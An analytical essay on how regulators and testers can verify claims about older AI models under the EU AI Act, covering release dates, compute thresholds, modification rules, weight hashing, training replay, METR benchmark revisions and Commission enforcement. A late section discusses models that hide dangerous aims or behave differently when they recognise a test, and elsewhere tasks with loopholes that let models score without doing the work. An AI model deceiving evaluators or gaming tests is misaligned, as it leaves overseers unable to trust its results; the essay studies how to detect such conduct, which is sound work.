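The EU's cut-off for general-purpose models depends on when a model is released, so the start of training rarely decides which rules apply there. A rule that exempted training runs already under way would first require agreement on what counts as a start. The European Commission dates a model's life from its large pre-training run, which may follow smaller experimental runs. If the cut-off were 1 June, a developer might test its methods on 500 chips on 28 May and begin the main run on 10,000 chips on 4 June. The developer would want the test to count as the start, but under the Commission's definition it would not.

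For the largest models, the Commission may hold a dated record. It expects providers to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes that developers notify the Commission when they commit the chips for pre-training. A notification sent at that point is good evidence, because the developer wrote it before anyone disputed the date. But notifications go to the Commission, not the public, and developers don't have to send them for smaller models.

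### When the model was released

A model's release usually leaves public traces. Companies announce launches, customers receive invoices, and the page of a downloadable model shows when the files appeared. Most of the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market are visible in this way, such as offering it through a chatbot, an app or a programming interface (API).

Other examples are much harder for an outsider to see. A model also counts as on the market if its developer copies it onto a customer's own computers, or uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. This partly answers the question of internal use that the Act left open. But a developer whose model went on public sale in September 2025 could now claim that it had been handling customers' requests internally since July, and nobody could check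 this without the developer's own records.

Another company's decision can also determine when a model counts as reaching the EU market. If a developer releases a model only outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats the model as reaching that market when the product does. If the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU, the customer becomes the provider instead of the developer.

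Developers also test new models on outsiders before launch. They commonly put the models on public comparison sites such as LMArena, switch some users of an existing product to the new version, or give selected business customers a private preview, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that Apple, Microsoft and other companies supported. The Act exempts testing before release but not testing "in real-world conditions", and it is unclear which of these practices are exempt.

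Developers would normally prefer such tests not to count as release, because release brings duties, but before a cut-off date they would want them to count. Suppose a developer gave three European banks a preview on 20 July 2025 and launched the model on 10 September. The developer has until August 2027 to comply if the preview counts as release, but otherwise the duties applied from launch. The evidence would be in contracts and access logs that only the developer and the banks can see.

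### How much computation it used

Whether a model passes the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or the American one of 10<sup>26</sup>, depends partly on what the developer has to count. The European Commission gives these instructions for the EU threshold:

| Developers must count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| Training that changes the weights, including fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
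| Generating private training data, including examples they discard | Generating data that anyone can access |
| The training behind any existing weights that they build into the model | Training a larger model whose outputs then teach this one |
| | Experiments that only taught the staff something, including failed ones |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to produce all 100. Anyone checking the total therefore also needs records of the 90 answers it discarded.

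The developer can then estimate the total from its hardware, using the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed the run achieved. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 989 trillion operations a second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, running for 25 days. If they averaged 50 per cent of peak speed, the total is 1.07 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the threshold. At 42 per cent it is 0.90 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below it. A journalist might discover the number of chips and the length of the run, but the developer's own logs are the main evidence of the percentage.

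For many large language models, the developer can instead use C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 300 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens comes to 0.90 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the two methods disagree widely, something in the account is wrong. Erben and colleagues suggest this check, but it is weak when all the inputs come from the developer. The formula also does not suit every model design.

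### What the 30 per cent margin allows

An estimate only has to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> may therefore have used anything from 0.63 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A report shows which side of the threshold a model is on only if the reported figure is below about 0.77 × 10<sup>25</sup> or above about 1.43 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

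The margin does not raise the threshold, so a model that really used 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is above it, whatever its developer reported. But if the developer's honest estimate was 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, it would have had no reason to notify the Commission, and an outsider who later found the true figure could not show bad faith from the error alone. Developers may also choose their method, so one that got 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> from one formula and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> from the other would be tempted to use the lower figure. The main check on this is that the Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which an investigator can examine.

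The Commission expects a provider whose model starts below the threshold to monitor its computation throughout the model's life, so the margin matters for earlier models. A model that began at a reported 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> could pass the threshold after a modest update, or could have passed it before release.

### Ways around a threshold

Computation is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and developers have several ways to get more ability from less training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four of them in relation to the AI Act and President Biden's executive order, which was still in force when they wrote. The Commission's guidelines have since dealt with some of these:

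| Technique | What the developer does | Effect that Pistillo and Villalobos report | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | A significant general gain, of about 2%, once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original computation | The developer's own fine-tuning counts |
| Model reuse | Uses one model to help train another, for example by teaching it with the first model's outputs | Up to about 10 times less training | The teaching model's own training does not count |
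| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | 20–76% less training | The original training counts, with no adjustment for the saving |
| More computation per answer | Lets a model work longer on each question | About 100 times less training, for 100 to 1,000 times more work per answer | Not counted |

Suppose a developer wants the abilities of a model that would take 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train from scratch. If it can use a model it already has to teach a smaller one, it might need only 0.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is far below the threshold. It might do this because smaller models are cheaper to run, without intending to avoid the law. Even an outsider who verified the computation perfectly would learn little about whether the new model is dangerous.

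Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adjusting the thresholds for each technique, for instance by assuming a tenfold saving when a developer reuses a model. A regulator could do this only if it knew which techniques the developer had used, and developers often keep this secret. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of specialised reasoning models that had described its training methods in detail.

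### When a general-purpose model becomes a new one

If a model has changed since the cut-off date, someone has to decide whether it is still the model the exemption covers. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, compare this to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. They conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so lawmakers have to choose where to draw the line.

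For general-purpose models, the Commission's rule depends on who makes the change. The original provider's updates still count as the same model, however much computation they take. Another firm becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that this test never applies to the original provider.

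Whether an updated model stays exempt can depend on who made the update. Suppose the invented model released in July 2025 used 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the update of February 2026 used another 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than a third of the original amount. If the developer made the update, the model stays exempt until August 2027. If another firm made the same update with the same data, that firm probably has to comply from the day it releases its version.

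Before the guidelines appeared, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that every modified version of an exempt model should also be exempt, because a firm can hardly document its changes to a model whose developer has not yet had to document the original. The Commission eased this difficulty by limiting the modifier's duties to the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified version counts as having it too, and the modifier takes on the evaluation and safety duties.

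A modifier also needs to know how much computation the original model took. If it cannot find out or estimate this, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> otherwise. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose at 10<sup>23</sup>. Suppose the original took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a firm uses 10<sup>23</sup> for fine-tuning. If the developer has published its total, the limit is a third of that, 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the firm is far below it. If the developer has kept the total secret and the firm cannot estimate it, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and the same fine-tuning makes the firm a provider.

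A third of the original computation is also a high threshold. In the three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos plotted, fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the training computation, yet it could significantly affect narrow skills, which might include detailed knowledge of dangerous chemistry. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach its threshold today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

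### When a high-risk system loses its exemption

High-risk systems follow a different rule and lose their exemption under Article 111 if their design changes significantly. According to Recital 177, a significant change is the same in substance as a "substantial modification", which the Act defines. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose.

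The definition fits exempt systems badly because it compares a change with what the provider foresaw in the conformity assessment, which providers of exempt systems never had to carry out. A checker therefore has no official baseline. CERRE identifies the same gap for general-purpose chat systems, which also lack an initial assessment.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the two terms match. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, a note by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the criteria are not fully identical because the exemption depends specifically on the system's design. Suppose a retailer bought software to rank job applicants and now uses it, unaltered, to choose which employees to promote. This change of purpose would end the exemption under the recital, which mentions purpose as well as design, but the exemption might survive under the wording of the Article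 alone.

CERRE considers harder cases involving a similar retailer. The company might use the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the score a candidate needs to be shortlisted. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one. Each change could alter who gets a job, and the Act does not clearly settle how to treat any of them. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on the question.

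The EU has faced this problem before with medical devices. Some devices certified under the old law could stay on sale during a transition if they did not change significantly. The authorities published examples of significant and minor software changes, with a flowchart for telling them apart. CERRE recommends similar lists for AI. These would help outsiders as well as companies, because examples are easier to apply than a general definition.

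Until then, a provider's best protection is a description of the system as it stood before the cut-off. SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies to record the types of data, typical inputs and outputs, decision thresholds, business purposes, technical setup and training methods. This record would supply the missing baseline, but the company writes and keeps it. The company also has a reason to describe the design loosely, because a description such as "software that ranks applicants with a language model" would still be true after almost any update.

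### Changes that leave the weights alone

A model can behave very differently even if its weights stay the same. CERRE distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the surrounding system, such as its standing instructions, data sources or tools, and from changes to safeguards, such as filters. Human supervision can change too. A developer that connects a chatbot to a company's email and lets it act without asking has made it far more powerful, but because this involves no training, the change would count as zero under the one-third test.

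For high-risk systems, adding a tool or weakening a filter can count as a substantial modification because the definition covers the whole system, whereas the guidelines for general-purpose models focus on training. A developer with systemic-risk duties must assess its model throughout its life, which should include such changes, but those duties do not yet apply to older models.

The change can also happen outside the product that the public uses. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. If the provider of the rating system updates its model, the alarm system may start missing patients, even though its own provider has changed nothing. An inspector who examined only the alarm system would find the design that its provider had documented.

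An outsider can sometimes notice a change in a system by asking it the same questions at regular intervals. Different answers suggest a change, but they do not show whether the provider altered the weights, the instructions or a filter, and chatbots often vary their answers even when nothing has changed.

### A fingerprint of the weights

Better evidence has to come from records that the developer cannot quietly rewrite. The simplest is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one number in the weights gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights, so the developer can publish it without giving anything away. It works as follows:

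1. The developer calculates the hash of the finished weights.
2. It publishes the hash, or an independent service signs it with the date.
3. Later, an auditor gets access to the weights and repeats the calculation.

If the hashes match, that exact file existed on or before the date. This does not prove that the developer had released the model by then, or that customers are now using that file. A mismatch does not prove that the model is legally new either, because routine compression changes the hash and the EU treats the result as the same model. A dishonest developer could also register the hashes of twenty versions and later reveal only the one that suits it. Developers should therefore publish the model's name and version beside the hash, and hash the standing instructions and filter settings too.

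At one gigabyte a second, a computer can hash a one-terabyte file in about 17 minutes. Anyone can do this for models with downloadable weights, and hosting sites often display the hash beside the file. Makers of closed models do not normally publish hashes, and customers could not check them without access to the weights.

### Replaying the training run

To show how a model was made, a developer has to keep records during training. In a proof-of-training method, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint (a complete copy of the unfinished model), along with the settings and the data used next, and publishes a hash of each checkpoint as training proceeds. A checker later picks some stretches at random, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results. The checker has to allow some tolerance because chips introduce small differences.

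Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the checker repeats 20. If the developer faked 10 per cent of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88 per cent. If it faked only 1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent. Repeating 20 stretches takes 2 per cent of the original computation, which for the 25-day run above means half a day on 10,000 chips. If each checkpoint is two terabytes, storing them all takes two petabytes.

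A successful replay is strong evidence about the data and computation in the declared run. If the developer published hashes along the way, it also shows when each stage had finished. But the developer could begin its records with a model it had already partly trained elsewhere. To address this, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) has the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that set the model's starting point. The paper's experiments used small language models such as GPT-2. No developer is publicly known to have let an outsider replay a frontier run, which would require handing over its most valuable secrets, including its weights, data and methods.

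### Logs from chips and data centres

A checker learns much less from logs, which often exist already. Cloud companies record which customer used which chips and for how long, for billing. Erben and colleagues list as an advantage of computation thresholds that these companies might be able to verify a customer's usage without seeing its proprietary information.

A checker who doesn't know how efficiently the chips ran can still calculate the maximum number of operations they could have performed. For 10,000 H100 chips over 25 days, the maximum is 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the run could have been above or below the threshold. For 4,000 chips over the same period, it is 0.85 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a run on those chips alone must have stayed below the threshold.

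The log cannot show that the developer did no training elsewhere. Erben and colleagues treat finding undeclared runs as a separate problem, and discuss monitoring large groups of chips and protecting whistleblowers. Logs also rarely show what the chips were computing. If a developer owns its data centre, it writes the log itself, so the log is no more independent than the developer's other statements. These checks remain proposals for frontier models, and keeping the logs would be easier than getting every large data centre to share them.

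### Tests inside secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter. This would let a developer and an outside tester work together without trusting each other:

1. The developer loads its encrypted weights into the sealed area, and the tester loads its questions.
2. The chip calculates hashes of the weights and of the test program.
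3. It runs the test and signs the result, together with the hashes, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with those the developer published earlier.

The signature proves that the test gave the stated result on a particular set of weights. The method doesn't reveal the weights to the tester or the questions to the developer. If the developer also served its customers from sealed hardware, customers could confirm that they were using the model it had registered before the cut-off date. Otherwise the developer could test one model and sell another. The method cannot show when training began or whether the test was any good, and it works only if nobody can break into the manufacturer's chip.

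In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype and ran standard tests with it on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published. This showed that the method works, but not what it would cost for a closed frontier model, which needs many chips working together. Newer data-centre chips, including the H100, have a protected mode, so persuading developers to use it may be a bigger obstacle than the hardware.

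### Runs that finished before anyone kept records

All these methods work best when the developer prepares in advance, so they work less well for earlier models. Hashing a 2025 model today proves only that the model exists today. The developer cannot recreate lost checkpoints from the finished weights, and retraining the model would cost as much as the first time without producing an identical copy. Cloud companies may have deleted their logs, and a test in secure hardware covers only the model being tested.

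Ordinary evidence may still exist, such as invoices, dated emails, software histories and the memories of staff. It can be enough to establish a release date, but will seldom show whether a training run used 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> or 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company can also lose its emails or choose which ones to produce. An outsider will often find it easier to disprove a claim than to confirm one. If a developer claims a July release, an archived announcement that the model was "available for the first time" in October 2025 seriously undermines the claim, but failing to find such an announcement does not confirm it.

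It can therefore be impossible to prove a developer's true claim or to refute a false one. The outcome depends on who has to produce the evidence. The European Commission places that burden on a provider that argues that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models despite being above the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission does not specify who must prove that a model was on the market before August 2025.

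That date has passed, but the cut-off for high-risk systems such as hiring software is still a year away. The provider of such a system could write the description that SRD Rechtsanwälte recommends, hash it together with the weights and settings, and have an independent service timestamp the hash. It could keep the contents secret until a dispute arose. If the provider waits until 2028, it will have only its own account of what the system was like before the cut-off.

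## Can an older model be judged under new tests?

Testers can judge an older model under new tests if someone has kept a working copy of it, and can sometimes estimate the result if they have the right records. When an evaluation rule changes, a regulator or developer can run the new test, convert the model's old score into an estimate for the new test, or accept the old result.

| Option | What someone must have kept | Main drawback |
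|---|---|---|
| Run the new test | The weights, plus the instructions, tools and filters that customers had | Slow, and impossible if the weights are gone |
| Convert the old score | The old score, the prompts and tools behind it, and other models' scores on both tests | Relies on an assumption about the older model that nobody can check without testing it |
| Accept the old result | The old test items, prompts and tools, the model's answers, and a description of its safeguards | Carries over any fault in the old test |

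Whether testers need the filters depends on what the rule is meant to measure. Testers switch them off to measure what a model can do, because someone who stole the weights would not have the filters. They need the filters as they were at the time if the rule concerns what an ordinary customer could have got from the product.

### Converting an old score

Suppose a test measures what percentage of a set of dangerous tasks a model completes, so a lower score indicates a safer model. A regulator replaces the test with a harder one, and three models that are still available are tested on both.

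| Model | Old test | New test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 41 | −9 |
| C | 60 | 49 | −11 |

The average drop is 10 points. Model D, which its developer has retired, scored 45 on the old test, so its converted score is about 35.

This assumes that the new test would have lowered D's score by about as much as it lowered the others. That is reasonable here because the three drops are similar and D's old score lies between theirs. But three models are not much evidence. The drops have a standard deviation of 1 point, so if D is the same kind of model, the usual 95 per cent range for its new score is 35 ± 4.3 × 1 × √(1 + 1/3), or roughly 30 to 40. If the new rule requires safeguards at scores of 38 or above, we can't tell from the conversion whether D needs them.

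The method fails for a model whose score is far from the others, since an old score of 8 would convert to −2. It also fails if D differs from the other models in a way that matters to the new test. If the new tasks require a web browser and D never learned to use one, it might score 10 on the new test. If D's training data included the old test's answers, its old score of 45 was already too high.

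The regulator also has to convert the limit to the new test's scale. If safeguards were required at scores of 40 or above on the old test, all four models needed them. If the regulator keeps the limit at 40 on the harder test, A and D no longer need safeguards, although neither has become less dangerous. The equivalent limit on the new test is about 30. Anyone who promises that earlier models will "meet the same standard" should therefore specify whether the score limit or the level of danger will stay the same.

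### How METR's new tests changed its old estimates

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. It measures a task's length by timing skilled people on it, and most of the tasks are in software engineering.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which took the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. METR also switched to different testing software. Its estimates for earlier models, in minutes, moved as follows:

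| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Most of the new estimates fell within the old, wide margins of error. GPT-5's old margin ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so its new estimate of 214 minutes is consistent with the old one. The newer margins are narrower but still large, and they don't account for errors in the task lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest.

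A simple conversion from old estimates to new ones can also go badly wrong. The estimates for the five more recent models in the table rose by 24 per cent on average. METR did not retest Claude Opus 4.1, whose old estimate was 114 minutes, and the same increase would give it about 141. That is plausible, though the individual increases, from 7 to 55 per cent, would put it anywhere between 122 and 177. For the later GPT-4 version, a 24 per cent increase would give 10.5 minutes, almost three times what METR measured.

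One possible reason is that tasks do not get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results without assuming a steady rise, and found that difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Both GPT-4 versions fall in the flat stretch, where a small change in measured ability can change the estimate a lot.

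METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR kept its old estimates for those three and marked them in a different colour on its chart, so readers can see which results it carried over.

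It also used the old software to run the new tasks on two models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, shortly before they were withdrawn. A regulator that knows a rule is about to change could ask for the same thing, since a test before retirement is much better evidence than a conversion afterwards.

The January tasks are already out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. To repeat a test like that in two years, someone would have to keep the graders' instructions and examples of their marking as well as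 the tasks.

### A correction without a new test

Scores can also change without new tests. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models. METR (2026) explained the mistake in a post later that month.

For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Its software included a penalty on steep curves, which made all of them a little too flat. If a model succeeds on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, its time horizon under METR's formula is 2 × 4<sup>1/β</sup> hours, where β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, the time horizon is 8 hours. If the penalty flattens the curve to 0.9, the time horizon rises to 9.3 hours, although the model performed no better. The error was largest for the strongest models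 because METR had few tasks long enough to show where they start to fail.

If a law had required extra safeguards for models at 10 hours or more, a model recorded at 11 hours in February could have dropped to about 9 in March and no longer needed them, even though neither its developer nor its testers had done anything. The January estimates in the table above predate this correction, so they were provisional too.

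METR could fix the mistake because it had kept the result of every attempt, not only the final estimates. It also publishes its data and code, so outsiders can look for other problems. One outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The overall rate of progress changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's figures are therefore better for judging how quickly models are improving than for deciding whether a particular model is above a fixed limit, as evaluation rules usually require.

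### Why an honest retest can give a different result

A model's score depends on the software around it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes trying a new model on a small practice set first, to choose suitable tools and fix accidental failures. METR then runs the main test, with six attempts at each task, and checks for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

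METR tested five models on the same old tasks in its old and new software. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old software and 6.0 in the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in the old and 164 in the new. Part of this was chance, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in the old software. On the revised tasks, the three models that METR compared got nearly the same results in both versions of the software.

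Someone retesting an old model therefore has to decide which tools to give it. They should use the tools available at the time of the first test to check the original result, and the best tools available now to find out how dangerous the model is today, because anyone misusing it can use them too. For example, a model that scored 30 with 2024 tools may score 45 with 2026 tools.

Leaked test items can make a score too high, though a suspicious pattern may have another cause. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, the estimates for most models barely moved, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 40 per cent, from just under 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible for the drop. METR suspects that the model was good at a handful of software optimisation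 tasks, which an outsider without those checks could have mistaken for a leak.

One advantage of using a new test on an older model is that the answers cannot be in the model's training data if testers wrote the questions after its training ended. That no longer holds once the developer updates the model with newer data, and by then the test's questions may also have spread online.

The test may also be badly matched to the model. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable. An older model might have the opposite problem and fail every task in a set of very long ones, which wouldn't show testers whether it could do the shorter tasks that still matter for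 safety.

Safeguards also change, so if a developer strengthens its filters in 2026 and a laboratory tests the product afterwards, a good result is weak evidence of what customers could get from it in 2025. Some results also vary by chance. METR found that, among tasks that take people about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A model close to a limit could therefore pass a test once and fail it the next time.

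### What it means that a model "passed"

When a developer says that its 2025 model passed its safety tests, it may mean only that the model stayed below the limit that applied at the time, on the test used at the time. A customer may take this to mean that the model is safe by today's standards. The developer can avoid the misunderstanding by being more exact, for example by saying, "In June 2025, with filters off and the tools listed here, the model completed 32 per cent of version 1 of the test, against a limit of 40." If a laboratory later gets 45 per cent with better tools, that statement is still true. But the model may need stronger safeguards, so a regulator should not treat the old pass as a reason to take no action.

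A worse result on a retest does not prove bad faith. A laboratory can narrow down the cause by running the old test twice, once with the original prompts and tools and once with current ones. If the original set-up gives 32 again and the current one gives 45, better methods explain the difference. If both give about 45, the original result was probably wrong, or the laboratory has a different model from the one the developer tested. Checking a fingerprint of the weights can rule out a different model.

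A wrong result may be an honest mistake, so what the developer knew at the time matters more than the error itself. For example, the developer may have left out techniques that testers already considered standard, as Anthropic admitted doing in some of its evaluations in 2024. This can be checked only if the developer kept the original prompts and tools, which it has little reason to do unless a rule or contract requires it.

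### What no test of a model's answers can show

Even a perfect retest would leave some safety claims unproved. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides a dangerous tendency during testing gives the same answers as a model without one. They think behavioural tests are good evidence that a model can do something, and are often adequate for showing narrow limits on its abilities or measuring bias, but cannot sufficiently show that a model has no hidden aims or does not deceive its users.

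The argument applies fully only to a model that hides its aims almost perfectly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim. If models with hidden aims always behave well in tests, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many tests the model passes. But if a test would expose four out of five such models, a pass reduces the chance to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2 per cent.

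The concern that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test is somewhat weaker for older models, which were probably worse at recognising tests than the newer ones Bengio and colleagues describe. A good result from a 2024 model is probably more trustworthy on this point than the same result from a 2026 model.

The argument is harder to apply to dangerous abilities. Seth and Sankarapu hold that tests can support claims about narrow limits on ability, but not claims of "bounded catastrophic capability." A rule about whether a model gives novices useful help with biological weapons could fall into either category. There is reason for caution even with ordinary abilities, since METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by more than half without any concealment.

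They propose adding evidence from inside the model, using three methods:

- a probe, a simple detector trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity;
- activation patching, which alters parts of that activity to see which ones cause a behaviour;
- a comparison of the model before and after its safety training.

In one cited study, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. The study needed access to the model's weights and internal activity, which outside testers rarely get.

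Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not mature enough to replace behavioural tests. They consider the most serious objection to their proposal to be that a probe can give the same result every time and still detect the wrong thing, so they want all three methods to agree. They think probes already work in secure hardware on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that full activation patching is not yet feasible on models above 405 billion. They would revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden aims before release through behavioural tests alone.

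For earlier models, these methods depend on what the developer has stored. A laboratory can run a probe on old weights if the developer still has them and allows access. The comparison also needs a copy of the model from before its safety training, which a developer won't have if it kept only the models it released.

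## Who checks these assurances, and what follows when one proves false?

A research laboratory can examine a developer's stored models only with the developer's permission. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models without needing such permission, mostly through its AI Office. California and New York have nothing similar. Most of the checking there is done by reviewers whom developers invite, employees who speak up and a few watchdog groups, and the penalties are much smaller.

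### How the EU can investigate a model

The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice. If those aren't enough, the AI Act lets it go further in four steps:

1. Under *Article 91*, it can request the documents that providers have to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. A provider is responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers wrote it.
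2. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk that the tests revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave a misleading answer, refused access to a model or ignored a requested measure.

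The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allow testers to ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. This access covers most of what a laboratory would need to retest an older model, as long as the provider has kept the model.

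The same rules require the outside experts to be independent. The Commission must consider any contracts they had with the provider or another provider during at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that recently worked for a developer could therefore have trouble qualifying, which may be a problem in a field with few experienced evaluators.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If a provider gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission could fine the provider until October 2031, or as late as October 2036 if it kept investigating. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider's information proves wrong.

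### What the powers mean for older models before August 2027

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission can't yet fine them for lacking a safety evaluation or a training summary. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in its WSGR Data Advisor, advises providers to work out which of their models the AI Office can already enforce against and to document their reasoning.

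A developer's claim to the extra time is easier to check. If a developer said that a private preview had put its model on the market before the cut-off date, the AI Office could ask for the contracts and access logs, because it needs the release date to judge whether the duties already apply. The Commission could fine the developer for a misleading answer, whether or not the model qualified for the extra time. This is probably the strongest current check on any assurance about an earlier model.

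It is less clear whether the AI Office could test a model that really is exempt. Article 92 allows an evaluation on two grounds. The first, that the provider may not be complying, does not fit a model whose duties haven't begun. The second is systemic risk, and there the article makes no exception for older models. On that reading, the AI Office could test a 2024 model next spring and the Commission could ask for its recall, so the extra time would delay routine duties but would not prevent action on new evidence of danger.

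A provider could reply that giving access to a model is itself one of the duties it has until August 2027 to meet. No court has ruled on this. The Commission would also find it harder to use its emergency powers to keep a model off the market before opening a case, because they require signs of an infringement and few duties apply to an exempt provider.

If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, Article 93 also lets the Commission make them binding and close the matter. A provider might promise, for instance, to keep its biological-weapons filters on a 2024 model until it retires the model. If it later switched them off, the Commission could reopen the case. Such a promise would be much harder to withdraw than one in a safety framework, but the Commission would have to be willing to negotiate it.

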